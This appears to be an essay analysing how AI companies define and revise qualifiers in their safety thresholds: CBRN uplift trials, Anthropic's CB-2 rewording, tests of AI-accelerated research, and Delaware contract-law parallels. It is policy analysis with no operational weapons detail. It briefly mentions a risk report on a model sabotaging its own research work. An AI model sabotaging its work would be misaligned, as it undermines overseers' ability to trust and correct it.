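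*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. A result at the 2% level would be a warning for Vaccaro and colleagues but unproven under these guidelines. The stricter level guards against false positives, which makes sense for a scientific literature where many results can't be repeated. It fits a safety threshold less well, because it makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, and a finding of "no significant uplift" may allow the company to release the model. Both works recommend that researchers publish the size of the effect and its margin of error, which would let readers apply whichever standard they prefer.

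### Amazon's rule for "material"

Amazon's policy uses the word "material", and a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights has published a trial with a definite rule for it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 non-experts who wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (The listed group sizes add up to 531.) Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Participants needed at least one relevant college-level course, except in the nuclear domain, which had no minimum, and people with a degree in the subject could not take part.

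The team divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group planned for a day with an ordinary search engine, then returned for a second day and revised their plans with an unreleased AI model.
- The control group planned for one day with the search engine.
- The treatment group planned for one day with the model.

This design let the authors measure "generative uplift" by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans that people wrote without the model. It also let them measure "revisionist uplift" by comparing each crossover participant's second plan with the first.

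Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. Specialists in terrorism, crime and security judged practical questions, such as whether the police would intervene. Each plan was graded four to six times.

The model's help counted as material only if at least one of these measures passed two tests in both comparisons. The gain had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and it had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which means one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability estimate.

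Gupta and colleagues also had experts judge how much of the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, with a bar of 10%. They compared the experts' estimates for the model-assisted plans with bars based mostly on how often real plots had succeeded. In the results below, the bar is in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
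|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not part of the scenario |

Only the radiological domain met the rule for material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the practical side of plans they had already written, but not the science. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so the model improved one kind of work and made the other worse. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters. When the team repeated the test, the model no longer met the rule.

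The chemical results show why the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model's chemical help as expert-level, the highest share of the four domains, yet people with a search engine wrote plans of about the same technical quality as people with the model. A company that tested only the answers might have concluded that the chemical risk was the most serious.

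### What the rule could miss

Gupta and colleagues explain most of their numbers. They chose the 10% bar for expert-level teaching after discussion with specialists, and they took the bars for delivery from databases of past plots. But they do not explain why they require a gain of 10% of the scale. The figure is round and easy to apply, but it has no obvious connection to danger. It is also small compared with the disagreement the team accepted between graders, since an adjudicator stepped in only when two scores differed by at least three points, or 30 percentage points. Averages over dozens of plans can still reveal a one-point gain, but it is hard to know what that gain would mean outside the trial.

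The rule favours gains from a high baseline. A rise in the estimated chance of success from 50% to 60% would pass the size test, but a rise from 1% to 9% would fail, even though it makes success nine times as likely. For attacks that could kill many people, the second rise might well be worse.

It can also miss small gains that build up over several stages. The team told the experts to grade each stage as if the earlier ones had worked, so the chance that a whole plan succeeds is roughly the product of the chances for each stage. (Anterola and colleagues multiply stages in the same way in their model of cyberattacks.) Suppose a plan has five stages and the model raises the chance of success at each one from 50% to 58%. The chance of completing all five would more than double, from about 3% to 6.6%, but neither the gain at each stage nor the overall gain would reach ten points.

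An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If the model took one participant in twenty from certain failure to certain success and did nothing for the others, the average success rate would rise by only five percentage points. Yet a threshold for helping novices towards weapons is presumably meant to cover the help that one participant received.

The requirement to pass both comparisons is harder to defend. A beginner who wants to cause harm usually starts without a plan, so it is not clear why the label "material" should be withheld from a model that helps a great deal with making a plan from scratch just because it adds little to an existing one. The revisionist comparison may also overstate the model's help. No group came back for a second day with only the search engine, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the four extra hours of work.

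The bars for delivery depend on how often past plots led to somebody using the weapon, which could mislead. According to the databases, 214 of 387 chemical plots did, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots, so the bars are 55% and 7%. The 11% estimate for chemical plans would have passed the radiological bar. The bars also do not measure uplift, because they compare the model-assisted plans with past plots and not with the control group's plans.

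The team's rule of using the lower estimate also affected a biological result. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties from the model-assisted biological plans at 2.6%, and the security specialists put it at 19.6%. The lower figure fell below the 4% bar, but the average, about 11%, would have been above it. The overall verdict would have been the same, because biology would still have failed the test for material uplift.

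Despite these weaknesses, Amazon's rule is much easier to check than the word it interprets. An outsider with the scores could recalculate every verdict, or replace the 10% with another figure and see which verdicts changed. Anthropic went the other way in October 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance and began to require an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that fixed tests might overlook new risks or be too cautious. That concern has some merit, and Gupta and colleagues expect their own thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve. But a company can revise a rule between trials and still set it before each one starts.

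### Trials with other tasks

Earlier trials were mostly too small to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues summarise a 2024 RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant. In the same year, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70, but each condition had only eight to ten people. In groups that small, a couple of unusually able participants could change the ratio a lot.

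Two 2026 studies of novices suggest that the choice of task matters at least as much as the number of participants. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* describes a preregistered randomised trial of 153 novices in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues summarise the trial as finding no significant uplift on its main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* reports that access to models improved accuracy by a factor of 4.16 among 57 novices working on biology problems at a computer.

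The two trials differed in their participants and methods as well as their tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of laboratory work. Still, the results are what one would expect if models are better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skills. A company could cite the laboratory trial to argue that models of that generation did not significantly help novices, and a critic could cite the computer trial to argue that they did. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so the laboratory trial fits its wording more closely. The computer trial might be better evidence about a threshold that covered only planning or design.

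Even the laboratory trial used a stand-in for the dangerous task, as any ethical trial must. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers test how well each stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, and publish the results so that others can use the same stand-ins. Because trials take months and models change much faster, they also propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and saving new trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would need a collection of trials that measured uplift in the same way, which the field does not yet have. Until it does, a finding about the models of mid-2025 is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

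### How Anthropic rewrote its test for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and still uses "significantly help". CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording several times. A similar threshold from March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy referred to models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In May, version 3.3 replaced the qualifier with a test of whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

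The older wording had become awkward. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after version 3.3, that the model might save even experts "substantial time" on work relevant to known weapons. Read literally, that sounds like significant help to a team that has experts. Anthropic could have replied that CB-2 concerned only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, so help with lesser ones did not count. But the older wording did not distinguish between the routine parts of such a project, where a model might save much time, and the parts that very few people in the world can do.

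Anthropic seems to have already made that distinction in practice. While version 3.1 was in force, it decided that its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed CB-2. It cited the model's limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. These limitations are good reasons to think the model could not replace a leading scientist, but weaker reasons to think it could not significantly help one.

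The revision changed several parts of the test at once, and they do not all point the same way:

| Part of the test | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | Take the place of a scarce specialist | Harder to cross |
| Work covered | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | The whole project, from design to deployment | Harder to cross |
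| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to cross as public AI improves |

The effect of the third change is unclear because a stronger team needs less from the model but also has less to gain from it. Overall, the new test is probably harder for a model to meet, because the first two changes affect every case and the lower bar for harm matters only for weapons in a particular range. In that sense Anthropic loosened its commitment. It also changed the test from how much a model helps to whether the model can do a particular job that few people can do.

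If a model let a team that already has a world-leading specialist finish a weapon in two years instead of five, most people would call the help significant. Under version 3.3 it would not count, because the team did not need the model to replace anyone. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how far a model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise.

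Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believed that its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. That may be true, but it would be true of any change that made the threshold harder to cross. To show that the meaning had stayed the same, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model over the old threshold would be over the new one. The example of the faster team suggests that a model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic more accurately wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to fit the danger it has in mind.

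The new wording is still an improvement for checking the verdict, because it provides a human standard to compare the model with. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic used a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The test involves predicting how genetic sequences will behave and designing new ones. Anthropic set one bar at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile at prediction but did not reach the 75th at design.

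Anthropic called success on this test "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. The people who took it spent at most three hours on it, while a weapons project would take far longer and involve many other kinds of work. "Functionally substitute" and "primary barrier" are also vague, and there is no decision rule for combining the test results into a verdict. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of a later model that Anthropic placed below CB-2. It describes the company's testing as focused on whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". If that description is right, Anthropic's tests still cover helping experts work faster, though its threshold no longer does, and they again rely on the qualifier "meaningfully".

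### Treating a model as over the line

For known weapons, Anthropic often avoids deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave uplift that called for stronger protection, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). These include tighter security against model theft and filters that block dangerous conversations. The practice has since become routine. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", and it used almost the same words when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5.

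This precautionary classification reduces the harm that a vague threshold can do, because a company that adds safeguards while the evidence is still unclear does not have to decide where "significantly" begins. Outsiders can also check it more easily. They can test whether Opus 5's filters are on by sending it suitable questions, whereas they would need a large trial to find out whether it significantly helps novices. One drawback is that the filters may block legitimate scientists' questions, though Anthropic exempts some trusted users.

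A less obvious drawback is that the company has less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.8 card that when safeguards are already in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the line, since the answer matters less to its overall assessment. On one automated biology test in that card, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven cases out of ten, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview succeeded in none. Anthropic thought the grading program had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It had prioritised new tests for CB-2 over better ones for CB-1 because it already applied the CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier. That is a sensible use of limited time if the protections are strong enough, but if models go far beyond the CB-1 line, the company may know less than it should about how much protection they need.

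Precaution is also easier when the safeguards are already built. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models, and its recommendations for the whole industry would probably require security against much more capable attackers. Anthropic has continued to argue that each model falls below the CB-2 threshold, though it admits some uncertainty. A company might have good reasons to treat thresholds differently, such as stronger evidence about CB-2 or the drawbacks of extra security for users. Without a stated burden of proof for each threshold, readers cannot tell which reason applies.

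The phrase "treat as having" can also describe different amounts of evidence. Anthropic ran trials with people before it concluded that it could not rule out the danger for Opus 4. It ran no uplift trials for Opus 4.8, because the model seemed no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. A system card could state in one sentence whether the company found that the model crossed the threshold, tested the model but could not rule that out, or applied the safeguards without trying to decide.

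## "Dramatic acceleration" of AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If models became good enough at this work, each generation could help build the next one faster, and dangerous abilities of every kind might arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic has had a threshold for this danger since October 2024 and has rewritten it at least four times.

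Two of Anthropic's commitments depend on how this threshold is worded. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold, and the outside review of heavily redacted risk reports applies only to such models. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

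### How Anthropic rewrote the phrase

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set the threshold at the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and quantified this using effective compute. This measure combines the computation used to train a model with improvements that make the computation more effective. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It attributed 4.2-fold to more computation, 2.8-fold to better algorithms and 3-fold to improvements made after the main training run. Acceleration would be dramatic if two years of growth at this rate happened in one year, which means growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

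The last of the three estimates, for improvements after training, was informal, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. The threshold would have been about 550-fold if those improvements had contributed 2-fold a year, and about 2,200-fold if they had contributed 4-fold. The definition also covered any such growth in the effective compute of "the world's most capable model", whatever the cause, so a company could have reached the threshold by buying enough chips, without any help from AI. Under a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would resolve unintended ambiguities, and Anthropic would try to clarify the wording in the next update.

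Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the idea of two years' progress in one but dropped effective compute and all the figures. It did address the cause, because a model now had to be capable of compressing the progress. But without a measure of progress, the threshold could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Version 2.1 was hard to read as a test of productivity, whereas the new threshold encouraged that reading by opening with a reference to accelerating "the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers".

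Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported difficulty assessing a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Version 3.0 has no entry-level threshold, but the same difficulty applies at least as much to the threshold that remained. Anthropic can test a model on a junior researcher's job, but it can't observe how the past year's research would have gone without AI.

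In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the ambiguity in favour of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". On its updates page, Anthropic said this clarified the definition without significantly changing the policy's substance, though the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes". The new baseline is surely one of them, since it replaces a historical rate that outsiders can measure, at least roughly, with a hypothetical rate that somebody has to imagine.

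### Why twice the progress takes more than twice the research

Anthropic gives an example of a doubled rate. If compute grows 3-fold in an ordinary year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two ordinary years of progress into one. Because progress compounds, effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The 9-fold baseline is only an illustration, and the current policy includes no estimate of the real one. With the 35-fold figure from 2025, the threshold would be 1,225-fold, about fifteen times higher.

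Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less, because researchers can improve algorithms but can't make chip factories deliver faster. If compute still grows 3-fold in the year, reaching 81-fold in total would require a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, equal to three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so twice the work does not produce twice the discoveries. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace would take nine times the labour. If AI only doubled the labour, the pace would rise by about 41%, and the year would look like this:

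3 (compute) × 4.7 (algorithms) ≈ 14-fold growth

That is well above 9-fold but far below 81-fold. Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up four to nine times to double overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times to keep it doubled, because discoveries get harder to find. These figures are very uncertain, but the gap between productivity and progress will appear in any model where progress depends on chips as well as labour.

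The choice of reading soon mattered in practice. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of the non-profit evaluator METR considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued in one of METR's *Notes* that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A gain of that size would arguably have already put Anthropic past its threshold under the productivity reading of version 3.0, but could fall far short under the reading Anthropic chose in April.

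### Progress that would have slowed without AI

Version 3.1 left open the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose effective compute grew 9-fold a year before AI contributed much to research. Good ideas then become scarcer, and growth would fall to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Without AI, a 9-fold increase would take two years, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been. That satisfies the doubling condition, although a chart of progress would show no acceleration.

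Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) settled this case in July by adding another baseline. Progress must now be double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help. In the example, growth would have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic explained in the changelog that steady or slowing progress does not count, however much AI contributes to it, because there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. Version 3.1 also required only that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but this must now seem likely.

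The extra baseline makes the test easier to check, since outsiders can compare current progress with past progress. It also suits the threshold's stated purpose of catching the start of dramatic self-improvement. But it makes the threshold harder to cross, and steady progress is not obviously safe. In the example, AI already accounts for half the rate of progress. If the models improved, or whatever had slowed the field went away, acceleration could begin quickly at a company that had depended on AI to do research for some time without crossing its threshold.

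In version 3.1, Anthropic added another route to the threshold, which covers part of this gap. Whatever the rate of progress, a model crosses the line if it could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, meaning "within a factor of 5". If the staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the models could cost up to $5 billion. The number clarifies the price, but whether a model crosses the line depends more on the word "fully". A model that could do everything except choose which projects to pursue would not cross it, because a few people would still be irreplaceable. Neither route would therefore apply if AI did 95% of the research while progress stayed steady.

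Under the doubling route, it must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff, more compute or general productivity. "Substantially" could mean a third of the extra progress or nearly all of it. "Plausible" sets a low burden of proof, which is the cautious choice because Anthropic can't escape the threshold merely by showing that another explanation is somewhat more likely. However, the sentence that introduces the test requires acceleration "for reasons that likely relate to" automation, and a 30% chance is plausible but not likely. Both words have been in the policy since April, and a reader can't tell which one applies in a close case.

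### A procedure for detecting a break

Anterola and colleagues offer a more mechanical test, meant as a minimum that every company could accept. It has three steps:

1. Measure progress. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and can absorb new ones as models master the old.
2. Fit a baseline trend to a fixed period, such as 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If the period moved forward with the data, gradual acceleration would keep steepening the trend line and no break might ever appear.
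3. Compare a company's latest leading model with one of its earlier leading models, at least three months older. The company has crossed the line if its score rose at least five times as fast as the baseline.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The baseline was the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score also rose by 16 points, but over 357 days. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline. Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold, which would have required a gain of about 30 points.

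The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Anterola and colleagues argue that this can match Anthropic's doubling if "several" means three. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months of progress, which is 12 extra months. A year at double the usual rate also produces 12 extra months.

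Equal totals do not make the tests equivalent. A company could advance at four times its old rate for years without reaching the factor of five. The result for Mythos Preview already exceeds Anthropic's factor of two, although it covers less than five months and its baseline comes from only two models. The procedure works as a floor, but a company that replaced a doubling test with it would loosen its commitment.

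The procedure can't show that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on compute also jumped, but they add that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause. That is reasonable, since new weapons risks would arrive sooner either way. Adopting this view would also remove "plausible" and "substantially attributable" from the test. Other problems would remain, such as a company delaying a release to make its progress look slower.

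### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The choice of measure became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It describes the model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

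*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy would have been the easiest to apply to this case. Researchers can convert a loss into effective compute by estimating how much computation an older method would have needed to reach it. A sevenfold change in slope suggests that the rate of progress much more than doubled, and version 2.1 did not require the acceleration to have a particular cause. Someone would still have had to do the conversion, project less than a year of data over a full year, and use the 2018–2024 baseline,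 which might be faster than OpenAI's rate from 2022 to 2025.

Under version 3.4 the answer is much less clear. The doubling route refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whether OpenAI's progress can count towards Anthropic's threshold. Even if it can, pretraining loss is not the same as "aggregate capabilities". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

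The reverse mismatch also seems to occur. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on December 5 that OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend while two capability indices, including ECI, had not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The cause is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the break to ordinary human work. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this explanation is more likely, automation might still be a "plausible" cause but not a "likely" one, so the result would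 depend on which of Anthropic's two words applies.

Anterola and colleagues' procedure gives opposite answers depending on the measure. With ECI there is apparently no break, so OpenAI has not crossed the line. With loss instead, OpenAI would have crossed it, with a factor of about seven sustained for more than three months. OpenAI's own threshold uses the same factor of five, but its example of a generation's improvement is the step from o1 to o3. o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o, which is older than both, so OpenAI probably did not have loss in mind.

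On balance, the loss data do not show that anyone has crossed Anthropic's current threshold, because the indices closer to "aggregate capabilities" did not move with loss. But they do show that a policy needs to specify its measure in advance. Both companies are now discussing such a measure. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and published Anthropic's own loss curve.

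### Anthropic's own rate of progress

Anthropic's models provide a more direct test of its threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. METR had investigated the company with unusual access and found that, on an internal version of ECI, Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR also judged that automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

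A factor of about two is very sensitive to how the trend is drawn. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart with a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, and found that a later slope of 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. Results can also differ between metrics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier study of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reported no acceleration on one of four measures.

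A more serious objection comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still running in late 2026. OpenAI's progress on ECI had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled about a year later. Anthropic's speedup might therefore have come from adopting the same technique later, rather than from AI automating its research.

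This objection also shows that the July wording is ambiguous. The new baseline is the fastest extended rate "we've observed" without significant help from AI. If that means Anthropic's own history, its recent progress is about double the baseline. If it includes what Anthropic has observed at OpenAI since 2024, its recent progress is only somewhat faster than the baseline, well short of double. But OpenAI's progress can serve as the baseline only if AI was not yet making "significant" contributions to its research in 2024, and Anthropic has not defined "significant" either.

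Outsiders can argue about the slope because METR published the chart. They have much less evidence for debating its cause, since the public version of the report omits most of what its authors found most informative, including their reasons for crediting automation.

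## "Material adverse effect" and "reasonable efforts" in contract law

Contracts worth billions of dollars also depend on qualifiers, even though the lawyers on both sides could have replaced these words. But in a contract dispute, a judge may have to decide whether an effect was "material" or an effort "reasonable", and explain the decision in public. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that sits without a jury, has heard many of the best-known American disputes.

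### "Material adverse effect"

Months can pass between the signing of a merger agreement and the buyer's payment. Most agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" during that time, but few set a numerical threshold for one.

In January 2001 Tyson Foods, the leading American chicken distributor, agreed to buy the beef company IBP for $30 a share. A severe winter then cut the supply of cattle, both companies had a poor start to the year, and Tyson tried to back out. IBP sued to make Tyson complete the purchase. The case, *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, depended partly on a circular definition of a material adverse effect as any event that had, or "reasonably could be expected to have", a material adverse effect on IBP's business or finances.

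Leo Strine, the judge, assessed materiality from the buyer's perspective. One bad quarter might matter a great deal to a short-term speculator, but Tyson was buying IBP as part of a long-term strategy. For such a buyer, Strine reasoned, the event had to damage the company's earning power over a period "measured in years rather than months". He also decided that the buyer should lose if the evidence was unclear, though he called this a difficult policy question. Merger agreements already deal with many specific risks, so he treated the general clause as a backstop against unknown events that seriously threaten the company's long-term earnings.

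IBP's operating earnings in the first quarter of 2001, adjusted for a windfall, were 64% lower than a year earlier. At that pace it would earn about $200 million in a year, compared with an average of about $386 million over five earlier years. Strine accepted that a whole year like that would matter to a reasonable buyer. But analysts expected IBP to recover, forecasting earnings of $1.50 to $1.74 a share for 2001 and $2.33 to $2.42 for 2002. Even the lowest of these forecasts average about $1.92, slightly more than IBP's average of $1.85 from 1996 to 1998, a period that included an earlier slump in the cattle trade. Strine ordered Tyson to complete the merger, though he was "confessedly torn".

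The judge settled whose view counted, what to compare the results with, how long the damage had to last and who had to prove it, but not how large a fall would be enough. The 64% figure was precise, but nobody could have interpreted it without those answers.

Strine also noticed that Tyson had not mentioned a material adverse effect when it first publicly explained why it was leaving. He took this as a sign of what Tyson had thought the clause meant when it signed. Critics of OpenAI were similarly suspicious of its late explanation of "in conjunction with".

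*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), a note by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, describes a 2018 decision believed to be the first in which a Delaware court let a buyer out of a deal because of a material adverse effect. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Soon afterwards, Akorn's business declined sharply. Its revenue for 2017 was 25% lower than in 2016, and its operating income fell by 105%, from a profit to a loss.

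Travis Laster, the judge in *Akorn*, applied Strine's test and reached the opposite result. Akorn's decline had already lasted a full year, showed no sign of ending, and came largely from new competition for its products. The agreement excluded problems that affected the whole industry unless they hit Akorn disproportionately, and this competition hurt Akorn much more than its rivals.

Fresenius had a second ground for withdrawing. Akorn had promised that it complied with drug regulations, and Fresenius could withdraw if breaches of that promise would reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. Akorn turned out to have serious problems with the reliability of its laboratory data. Laster estimated that fixing them, including the delay to new products, would cost about $900 million, or about 21% of the deal's $4.3 billion valuation of Akorn's shares. He found that amount material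 but warned against treating any particular percentage as a fixed line. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result that December.

His caution was sensible, because the 21% figure was a rough estimate. The two sides had proposed very different costs, and Laster had to choose a figure between them. A fixed threshold of 20% would have been $860 million, only $40 million below his estimate, so the parties would have fought over a few million dollars in a forecast. A company that replaced "significantly help" with a 20% gain in a novice's chance of success could expect similar arguments about how it measured the gain.

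Still, lawyers know more about the phrase after the two cases. A 64% fall in one quarter was not enough when forecasters expected a recovery, but a year of collapse with no end in sight was. Although the cases are far apart, a lawyer can at least ask which one a new dispute resembles more. AI companies also publish verdicts on their models in system cards, and these could build up in the same way if companies explained which facts decided each case. They would carry less weight, though, because the company writes the test and judges its own model.

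*Akorn* also shows that borrowing a word from the law does not settle its meaning. The agreement separately required Akorn to meet its obligations "in all material respects", which Laster read as a far lower bar than a material adverse effect, meant to exclude trivial and nitpicking complaints. "Material" therefore set two different bars in the same agreement, and it has a third meaning in securities law, where it depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important. The word's legal history could support either a high or a low bar for "material uplift" in Amazon's policy.

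### Efforts compared with one's own or with other companies'

Some qualifiers describe how hard a company must try. They often appear in earnouts, where the buyer of a business pays part of the price later, and only if the business meets certain targets. The buyer controls the business by then and may save money if it misses the targets, so the seller usually wants a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts". A drafter can define these efforts by what similar companies would do or by what the buyer normally does.

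The contract in *Himawan v. Cephalon* (2024) used the first method. Cephalon, a drug company, had bought the developer of an antibody and promised further payments if regulators approved the antibody for an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus. The contract required Cephalon to make the efforts that a company with substantially the same resources and expertise would make, taking cost into account. In an earlier trial, the drug had reduced a biological marker of the disease but had not relieved symptoms better than a placebo. Cephalon, and later its new owner Teva, gave up on developing the drug for that disease.

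The sellers sued and lost. The judge, Sam Glasscock, decided that they had not shown that a company in the buyer's position would have continued. Such a test is hard to apply because no other company has the same drug, trial results and costs. Rivals were developing treatments for the same disease, but a rival with a more promising drug had better reasons to continue. The court therefore had to consider what a hypothetical company would have done.

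Johnson & Johnson made a more specific promise when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten targets, eight of them for regulatory clearance. Auris worried that Johnson & Johnson would favour Verb, a competing robot Johnson & Johnson was already developing. The agreement therefore defined commercially reasonable efforts by reference to Johnson & Johnson's "usual practice" for "priority medical device products of similar commercial potential" at a similar stage.

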